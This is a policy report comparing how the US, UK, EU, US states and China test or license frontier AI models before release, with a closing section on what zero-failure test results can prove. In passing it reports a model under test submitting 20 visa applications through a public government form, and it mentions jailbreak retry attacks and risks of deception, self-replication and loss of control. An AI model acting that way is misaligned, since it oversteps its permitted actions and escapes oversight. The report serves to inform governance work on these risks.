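In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to create a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models reach the threshold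 and so count as "covered frontier models".

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If it would be, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can make critical infrastructure more secure. A water company, for example, might use it to find weaknesses in its network before criminals have the same tool.

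The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted only 14.

The threshold measures how well a model can hack, so a covered model is not necessarily unsafe. A company might control access to a very capable model so tightly that it poses little danger. The order does not define how much risk is acceptable, so a developer that takes part gives the government a chance to examine its model but does not prove that the model is safe.

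### The unpublished framework

Officials completed the framework by the order's deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The White House went through it with companies on 4 August but does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that may see the details. In November the government declined to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached after a freedom of information lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

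Most of what outsiders know comes from people who spoke to journalists. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download and run. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log everyone who does. The review would involve officials from several parts of the administration rather than from a single agency.

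Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. This makes the tests more relevant, because an early version may behave differently from the released product. But it leaves the developer less time to fix a problem, and the company may already have announced a launch date.

The vague definition matters less for the largest companies, which can ask officials what it means. A smaller developer that has not seen the framework may not know whether the government expects it to take part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. If the threshold were too high, a dangerous model could miss the review, and nobody outside government would be able to tell.

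### What CAISI tests

Most public information about American testing concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The order does not name CAISI and gives NIST only a consulting role. CAISI tests models under its own agreements with developers, which are also voluntary.

In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its earlier ones. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. It tests models before and after release for capabilities that matter to national security. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities.

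Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards weakened or removed. If a tester asks an ordinary chatbot to write software that would shut down a hospital's computers and it refuses, the tester learns something about the safeguard, but not whether the model could write the software if someone got around the refusal. Testing a version without safeguards shows whether it could. The tester needs both versions to judge the risk of the final product, since a very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer than a less capable one with none.

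According to NIST, the agreements support information sharing and lead to voluntary product improvements. They do not give CAISI the power to require improvements. The section on test results discusses how much a good result proves.

CAISI's position has become less secure since May. By late October it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though many people still use the old one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), also from the Associated Press, says the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This won't necessarily change any results, but a scientist may find it harder to report bad news about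 a model the White House wants released, or good news about one whose developer is in a dispute with the White House.

The centre also uses tests that outside companies develop. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of tests from Scale AI that should help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Such partnerships let a small centre cover more dangers than its own staff could, but it then needs people who can tell whether a supplier's test is sound.

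### What follows from a bad result

The order attaches almost no formal consequences to an assessment's results. Agencies may share their assessments with the developer, and the two sides choose who gets early access. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. A developer could therefore receive an alarming result and release the model the next day without breaking the order.

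Events in June suggest that a company would be unwise to try. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which recounts these events, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June, though the two think tanks usually disagree about regulation.

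Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully create a compulsory permit scheme without a statute, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. This may be right, but the administration has not needed a formal scheme. The Commerce Department used existing export controls against one company, and OpenAI agreed to a request, which is harder for a court to strike down than an order.

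These events took place before the framework was finished, so they show what officials do when a model worries them, not how the August procedure works. Even so, every developer that joins the framework knows about them. In practice, the government decides case by case what happens after a bad result, without published criteria.

The administration has since announced two other duties, neither of which appears in Executive Order 14409. In October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models (Aydogan, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, 2026). Anthropic had just disclosed that a model it was testing had sent 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. None were processed. The task force named no penalty for companies that fail to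 report. It has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded after the country's 2023 AI safety summit, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and the risk of misuse. It has no legal right to see a model before release, so it depends on agreements with developers, who are mostly American.

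In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. It had reversed that decision by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Two days later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Another government could therefore interrupt the institute's work, through no fault of the institute, by asking developers to withhold their models.

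The head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, called in December for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, including open ones. She compared such testing to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she contrasted the institute's budget of £80 million a year with global spending on AI of more than £2 trillion. That ratio of 25,000 to 1 exaggerates the gap, because most of the £2 trillion goes on things testers don't have to match, such as data centres.

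The next day, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued that the United States and China dominate frontier AI, so a British law would do little to restrain it and might leave Britain without the technology it needs for defence. The government prefers an international agreement and plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek one, but says it could introduce protections earlier.

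Reynolds's concern is reasonable, because a company can delay a British launch more easily than an American one, but it applies mainly to demands that companies don't already accept. Several developers already let the institute test their models, so a law that required only this would change little for them, unless it also gave the institute power to refuse a release. A harder case arose this year. If the US government told a company to withhold a model and Britain required a test, the company could obey both only by not launching in Britain. A British law would not have solved that problem and might have made it worse for British users.

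### What the binding rules require

The three American state laws apply mainly to large frontier developers. New York and California set the revenue threshold for their main duties at $500 million a year. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, which begin in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

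Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that their failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice.

| Rule | What the developer must show | To whom | When | Can officials block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and critical incidents | The public; incidents go to the state | Model report by release; incidents within 15 days | No, but the state can seek fines |
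| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework and critical incidents | The public; incidents go to the state | Incidents within 72 hours | No; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit | The public, the state and an auditor | Audits every year from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | That it has tested the model, reduced systemic risks, secured the model and reported serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Throughout the model's life | No approval needed, but the Commission can later demand limits, withdrawal or recall |
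| EU Code of Practice | A safety framework, and a report on why the model's risks are acceptable | The AI Office | Model report by release | No, but signatories promise not to release a model whose risks they find unacceptable |

The state laws make it easier to catch a company that breaks its own promises. If a developer's framework says it will test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons, and it releases a model without that test, the state can enforce that specific commitment. But the developer writes the framework, so a company that promises less leaves the state less to enforce. The Illinois audit adds an outside check, but it has the usual limits of an audit against a company's own policy.

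The EU rules go further because they cover the risk itself as well as the company's plans. Under the Code, the developer must tell the AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable, which is close to the argument in a safety case. But the developer makes that judgment first, and the AI Office may not have read the report by the time the model is on sale.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires a signatory to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance. The signatory must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. For example, if the manager who owns the risk would also receive a bonus for launching the model, someone else has to be in a position to disagree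 with that manager.

### A compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI has proposed a middle course for the United States. Its blueprint, published on 2 June 2026, would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had the expertise and capacity. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces the proposal and comments on each part.

CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes, but the developer would make the final decision on release and would have to publish the findings and how it responded. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline, for instance because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

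The duty to publish gives this scheme some force. Suppose CAISI found that a user could, within an hour, get around a model's protections against helping people make nerve gas. The developer would have to publish that finding, presumably without the method, and explain why it was releasing the model anyway. Customers, journalists and insurers would read the explanation, and a court might read it later if somebody used the model in an attack, so most companies would probably fix the problem before release.

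Khan thinks this combination of publicity and later liability is workable for most of the framework but weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo a chemical attack. Khan accepts that it is legitimate to avoid making one government office the gatekeeper for a whole industry, but in doing so the proposal removes the only firm way to stop a release.

Other parts of the blueprint depend on unfinished work. Khan points out that it never defines "severe risk", and that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. CAISI would develop the measures with the companies it evaluates. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. If Congress overrode them before the federal tests were ready, the country would have fewer working rules than it has now.

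### Why the evaluator's capacity decides the strength of the check

Because of the deadline, the scheme's strength depends on how much testing CAISI can do. Suppose five companies each submit a model on the same day and release it as soon as the rules allow. If each evaluation takes one team 30 days and the deadline is 45 days, CAISI needs five teams to finish all the evaluations in time.

| Teams at CAISI | Evaluations finished by the deadline | Models released without a finished evaluation | Day the last model comes out if all must wait for a result |
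|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 150 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 90 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 30 |

With two teams, CAISI would complete only two of the five evaluations the law would require. The wording of the law is the same in every row, so a legislator could weaken it through the budget without voting to change it. Under OpenAI's rule, a company that dislikes being tested benefits when CAISI is short of staff. If models instead had to wait for a result before release, a staff shortage would cause delays, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby for a bigger CAISI.

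Evaluations of the models that most need checking would probably be the most likely to miss the deadline, because testers may have to invent a test for an unfamiliar ability, which takes more time. A company might also cause a delay by giving testers poor access. Congress could prevent this by starting the testing period only when CAISI has everything it asked for.

CAISI could meet every deadline by testing less thoroughly, so finishing on time would not show whether it had enough capacity. The 40 evaluations it had completed by May show that it can work with companies repeatedly, but not whether it has enough capacity, because an evaluation could mean a week of standard questions or two months of experts trying to misuse the model.

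Khan estimates that a House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year. He expects skilled people and classified computers to be harder to get than ordinary computing power, because AI companies pay far more than the government does and employ most people with the right experience. But the country has only about five frontier developers, so Khan suggests that government staff could assess them directly instead of certifying a new industry of private assessors.

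Khan also suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI misses the deadline. In the example, a 15-day extension would let two teams finish four of the five evaluations. A company with a harmless model would lose two weeks of sales, which seems a modest loss if the alternative is releasing three untested models. An extension would not help much if CAISI had only one team, so it can help in busy months but can't make up for a shortage of staff.

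Congress has since moved towards a stronger version. In September, OpenAI asked it to pass mandatory rules, including evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The same month, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, three other serious proposals included a power to block, and none of them would override stronger state laws. A power to block makes testers' mistakes more serious, whether they fail a safe model or pass an unsafe one, so these proposals need a capable evaluator at least as much as OpenAI's does.

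### The case for keeping tests voluntary

Supporters of voluntary tests worry most about speed. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releasing American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. A month is a long time in this industry, and a compulsory review would delay every covered model, including the safe ones.

The voluntary approach has also delayed releases, which weakens this argument. OpenAI waited twelve days to launch GPT-5.6 widely, with no published limit on the wait, and objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default. A law with a fixed deadline might cause more delay on average, but companies could plan for it.

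There are also good reasons for secrecy. A developer will be more willing to share an unreleased model that lacks safeguards if it trusts the government not to leak it. Publishing the hacking tests could help developers train their models to pass them, and might give attackers ideas. These reasons justify keeping the models and test questions secret, but not the rules of the procedure. The government could publish its definition of a covered model, the steps after a bad result and the criteria for trusted partners without revealing the tests.

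Secrecy about the rules also favours the companies that already know them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise in which government-funded research centres would check the classified tests. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. This would add time and cost, but give the NSA's judgement an outside check without making the tests public.

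The James Madison Institute has a different objection to vetting, which is that a government able to hold up a company's revenue can demand concessions, and these might spread from security to what a model may say about politics. The danger is real, but calling the vetting voluntary does little to reduce it. The Center for American Progress describes the same danger under the present arrangement, where officials can secretly favour one company over another. It wants any power to restrict models to come with disclosure and court review. Those protections require a law, so this objection to compulsory testing is also a reason to legislate. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* adds that the order already provides for the benchmark a compulsory scheme would need.

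Foreign models are the hardest problem for both approaches. The voluntary framework relies on developers seeking the American government's goodwill, which a Chinese developer has little reason to do, according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A compulsory test could apply to foreign companies that sell access to their models in the United States, but it would be difficult to enforce against an open model that anyone can download from abroad. CAISI could still download and test such a model, then warn hospitals and power companies about what it can do, but it could not delay the release or recall every copy. Testing before release is therefore more important for open models than for closed ones, whose developers can still restrict access later, yet the American framework covers only closed models.

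## China's approval before release and the case for licences

In China, a company may not offer a chatbot or an image generator to the public until the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has reviewed it and added it to a list. None of the American, British or EU rules for frontier models requires that kind of approval.

The legal basis is a set of interim measures on generative AI that seven government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means nearly every public chatbot. It requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator, but doesn't mention a licence.

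Scholars have disagreed about whether China's filing requirement amounts to a licence. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, contrasts Angela Zhang, who wrote that many companies now merely file their assessments with local offices, with Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 and found that officials test public products before launch and can keep them offline, which makes the filing a licence in effect.

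### From self-assessment to a filing number

The Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the procedure.

1. The company gets a form from the provincial office of the CAC, assesses its own service and writes a safety report.
2. It submits the report with its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also gives officials accounts for trying the service.
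3. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company changes the documents or the model, following the office's feedback, and applies again.
4. The national CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out its own technical review. A company that fails here has to start the filing again.
5. A company that passes receives a filing number, and the CAC publishes its name.

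The company must provide some test accounts with its extra content filters on and others with them off, so officials can see how much of a chatbot's good behaviour comes from the model and how much comes from the filters blocking bad answers.

Companies may do the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it. The 2024 version of the technical standard required signatures from the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part (*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, 2024). Named signatories make it harder for a company to blame a bad report on a junior employee.

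Companies that build an app on somebody else's filed model only have to register with the provincial office and don't have to submit a safety report.

### What the standard measures

The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and replaced most of the content of the 2024 document, TC260-003. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full translation of the 2025 standard, which lists 31 risks. An answer or a piece of training data counts as clean if it contains none of the risks that apply to it.

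| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample of no fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% clean |
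| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% clean |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

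The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords. It should update the keywords weekly and the question banks monthly. The thresholds are the same as in 2024, but the 2025 standard keeps only the 90% rate for answers and the 5% limit for data sources in its main text. It puts the sample sizes, question bank sizes and refusal rates in an appendix of reference methods.

The 90% pass rate allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. It is stricter than it sounds because the questions are chosen to provoke bad answers and the standard applies the rate to the model's raw output, before any filter.

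A more serious weakness is that the pass rate combines all the risks. The bank must have at least 50 questions on each form of discrimination and each kind of politically or socially harmful content, and at least 20 on each of the other risks. Suppose a company's bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them on promoting terrorism, and its model gives a bad answer to all 50 but to no others. The model's expected score is 97.5%, so it passes easily. The refusal test has the same weakness. If 20 of its 500 questions concern terrorism, a model that answers all 20 and refuses the rest has a refusal rate of 96%.

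Officials seem to ask for more than the written minimum. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the number in the standard. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

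Nobody has published the questions that officials put to the models. According to the Financial Times, as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, officials test a model's answers in batches, and many of the questions concern politically sensitive subjects. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing, but Bit Wise doesn't know to whom. A company can therefore meet every number in the table and still fail. Euronews (2024) describes a company that failed its first round for reasons it didn't understand and passed later after guesswork.

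### Approvals, refusals and delays

The number of approved services has grown quickly. The figures for 2024 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, those for 2025 from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

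| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC approved 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in the whole of 2025. It doesn't publish refusals, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, although some companies may repeat this for a long time. In May 2024, a Chinese news outlet estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed the filing. The rest hadn't necessarily failed, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to release them.

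ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* puts the usual wait for approval at two to five months, but Apple has waited far longer. In 2024 a senior CAC official warned that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" unless they used an already approved Chinese model, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). Apple chose Alibaba's models, but their joint applications stalled in 2025. People familiar with the matter blamed tension between China and the United States, according to a Financial Times report quoted by 9to5Mac.

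The CAC added Apple's service to its list on 15 July 2026 (Tolomia, 2026, *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*). The service had still not launched in mainland China in mid-October, according to *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026). If the account of the 2025 delay is right, the regulator held up a product for reasons unrelated to how the product behaved.

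### What the tests leave out

Of the 31 risks, eight concern content that violates "socialist core values". This category includes subverting state power and harming the national image, as well as violence, pornography and terrorism. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to sensitive uses such as medical advice.

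All of these are faults in what a model says. The standard doesn't test whether a model can break into a computer network, help someone make a biological weapon, deceive its developers or copy itself to another machine. A question about making nerve gas might come up under terrorism, but officials couldn't tell from a refusal whether the model was able to answer.

The 2024 document told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. It set no test or threshold for any of these dangers, and the 2025 standard drops the passage.

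The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies issued in September 2025, covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But it is guidance and adds no test to the filing procedure. The main new rules of 2026 deal with AI that imitates human companionship. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview for companies by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), treats those rules as the point at which the regulatory system had largely taken shape.

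ChinaTalk notes that the filing also leaves out companies' internal use of AI, military and other non-public research, and services abroad. A laboratory could therefore build a dangerous model and use it internally without any contact with the regulator. Most new versions of a model do not appear separately either. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, although they differ a great deal in their ability to reason. The standard tells companies to repeat their assessment after an important update, but they carry out that assessment themselves.

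### The argument for licences

Supporters of licences argue that a developer can produce evidence about its system far more easily than a regulator can, because it has the training records, the test results and the engineers. If it needs permission to release the system, it has to share that evidence before anyone is hurt. This is a reason to put the burden of proof on developers, as Wasil and colleagues propose. Some developers have also supported licences. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models and could take a licence away.

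China offers supporters of licences some practical encouragement. Its officials get access to models before launch, send them back for changes and still approve hundreds of services a year. Bit Wise points out that the same process could become a strong tool for governing frontier risks. The CAC would have to add the right tests, but it wouldn't need to persuade companies to take part.

### The argument against

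Opponents reply that nobody knows what a licence for a frontier model should certify. A medicine treats a stated illness, so a trial can compare patients who take it with those who don't. A general model has no single use, and experts don't agree on how to measure the chance that it escapes human control. China's standard doesn't solve this problem. It can set precise pass rates because the government has decided which answers are wrong, and it leaves out the risks that are hardest to measure. A licensing authority could instead judge a developer's whole argument for safety, but the outcome would then depend heavily on the judgement of a few officials.

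Another objection is that approval protects large companies. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argue that licences would concentrate the industry, and that a flaw in one of a few dominant models would then spread to everything built on it. Evidence from China gives the objection some support. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek are among the organisations that drafted the standard their own products have to meet. The easier route for apps also pushes small companies towards models that already have approval. But a market with 1,245 filed services is hardly closed, even if some companies have filed several. The effect would probably be stronger for frontier models, where the tests cost more and there are already few developers.

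Delaying a release can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Milton Friedman argued that drug regulators are too cautious because the public blames them for a harmful drug they approve, while the patients who die waiting for a good one remain unknown. How much this matters depends on how well the review works. Suppose that ten AI tools for diagnosing heart disease come up for approval. Nine would each prevent 200 deaths a year, and one has a fault that would cause 1,000 deaths before anyone noticed. A four-month review of all ten leads to about 600 deaths through delay and prevents 1,000 if it finds the fault. If reviewers have only an even chance of finding it, the review prevents 500 deaths on average, fewer than the delay causes. Waiting for a new chatbot usually does much less harm, but if the agency's tests are poor, the delay still provides very little protection.

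Some Chinese officials have similar worries about competition. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that they hesitate to regulate too heavily in case the country falls behind.

One objection to licences is that the licensor may censor, and China's regulator does use approval to control political speech. The rule against excessive refusals makes that control more thorough, because a model can't pass by declining every question about China's political system. The standard limits such refusals to 5%, so the model has to give answers that don't harm the national image.

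A democratic government would start from different laws, but it could also be tempted to add conditions on models' output. The best protection is to define the grounds for refusal narrowly, such as serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and to require published reasons that a court can review. China's procedure has neither narrow grounds nor published reasons, so it is better evidence of what unrestricted licensing allows than of how licensing works in general.

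### The comparison with medicines

People who want licences often point to how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. This usually makes people think of clinical trials, in which a company gives a new drug to patients and measures the effects. But the FDA also reviews medical devices that use AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, and its procedure for most of them is much less demanding.

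Most of these devices reach the market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one that is already legally on sale, and usually doesn't have to run a clinical trial. The FDA requires more evidence for devices that pose the greatest risk or have no suitable predecessor.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined the public summaries for 130 AI devices that the FDA had approved or cleared between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 126 devices described only retrospective studies, which test software on data that hospitals had already collected. None of the 54 devices that the researchers classed as high-risk had a prospective study, which follows the device's use on new patients. The summaries for 93 devices reported no testing at more than one site.

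Those gaps matter because software that does well on old files can do badly in use, as Amsterdam found with its welfare model. Wu and colleagues trained their own models to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and the models performed worse on images from other hospitals. The FDA may have seen studies that the summaries left out, and the figures stop in 2020. Lighter evidence may also be reasonable for a tool whose results a radiologist checks. Still, regulating AI "like the FDA" would not necessarily mean a trial for every product, since most medical AI has not had one.

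Approval by similarity would work especially badly for frontier models. If a regulator accepted any new model that scored at most five percentage points higher than its predecessor on a set of hacking tasks, a developer could go from 20% to 60% in eight releases without a full review. China's rule for apps carries a similar risk, because it relies on the approval of the underlying model even when the app uses that model for a different purpose. A regulator licensing frontier models would need to compare each release with a fixed limit on dangerous capabilities or risk, even if the release closely resembled the previous one.

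The FDA has one clear advantage over the CAC in that it publishes summaries of the evidence behind its decisions, which let Wu and colleagues count the missing trials. The CAC publishes the names of the services that passed but not the evidence, so nobody outside the Chinese government can do the same count there.

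## What test results can show

A published test result lets outsiders see what a developer checked, but even a perfect result supports only a limited claim. If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 30,000 trials, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. At a billion uses a day, that rate would produce 100,000 dangerous answers daily.

### The bound for a test with no failures

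Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes one trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers who see no failures want to know how large p could still be. By convention, they rule out any p for which the chance of seeing no failures is below 5%.

1. Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
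3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes all n tests, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Drug companies use the same rule when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial because, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, the drug may still cause it.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a billion uses |
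|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. Each group of users also has its own bound, based on the trials that represent that group. If only 300 of the 30,000 trials were in Welsh, the bound for Welsh speakers would be 1 in 100.

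Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by concentrating on risky requests. Suppose 1 in 1,000 uses involves a request that could lead to a dangerous answer. A billion uses a day would then include a million risky requests, and 30,000 clean trials on such requests would put the upper limit on failures at about 100 a day. But the testers would have to know which requests are risky and how often people make them. The calculation leaves out any risky request that nobody thought of.

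### Lessons from aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

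Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if testers start with no other knowledge and a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. Testers could expect a million hours without failure after such a short test only if they already expected that before the test. Longer testing also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often appear first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

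Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and many answers take only seconds. Three million trials may therefore be feasible, but somebody has to judge three million answers. Developers often give this job to another AI model, which also makes mistakes. If that model misses half of all failures, the bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n.

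### Where the assumptions fail

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent, that testers draw them from real use, and that the system stays the same afterwards. None of these assumptions holds well for AI.

Trials are often not independent because testers write many versions of the same question. If they produce 30,000 prompts by varying 300 templates, the results may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials. Malicious users' prompts aren't a random sample either. If an attack works once in 10,000 attempts and a criminal's software tries it 30,000 times, it has a 95% chance of working at least once, and the criminal can then share whatever worked.

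Real use also differs from the test because people find new uses. A developer might test a chatbot on homework questions and later find that nurses are using it to check drug doses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce this problem at OpenAI. The researchers took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After release, the researchers used the same method on real conversations to check their forecasts.

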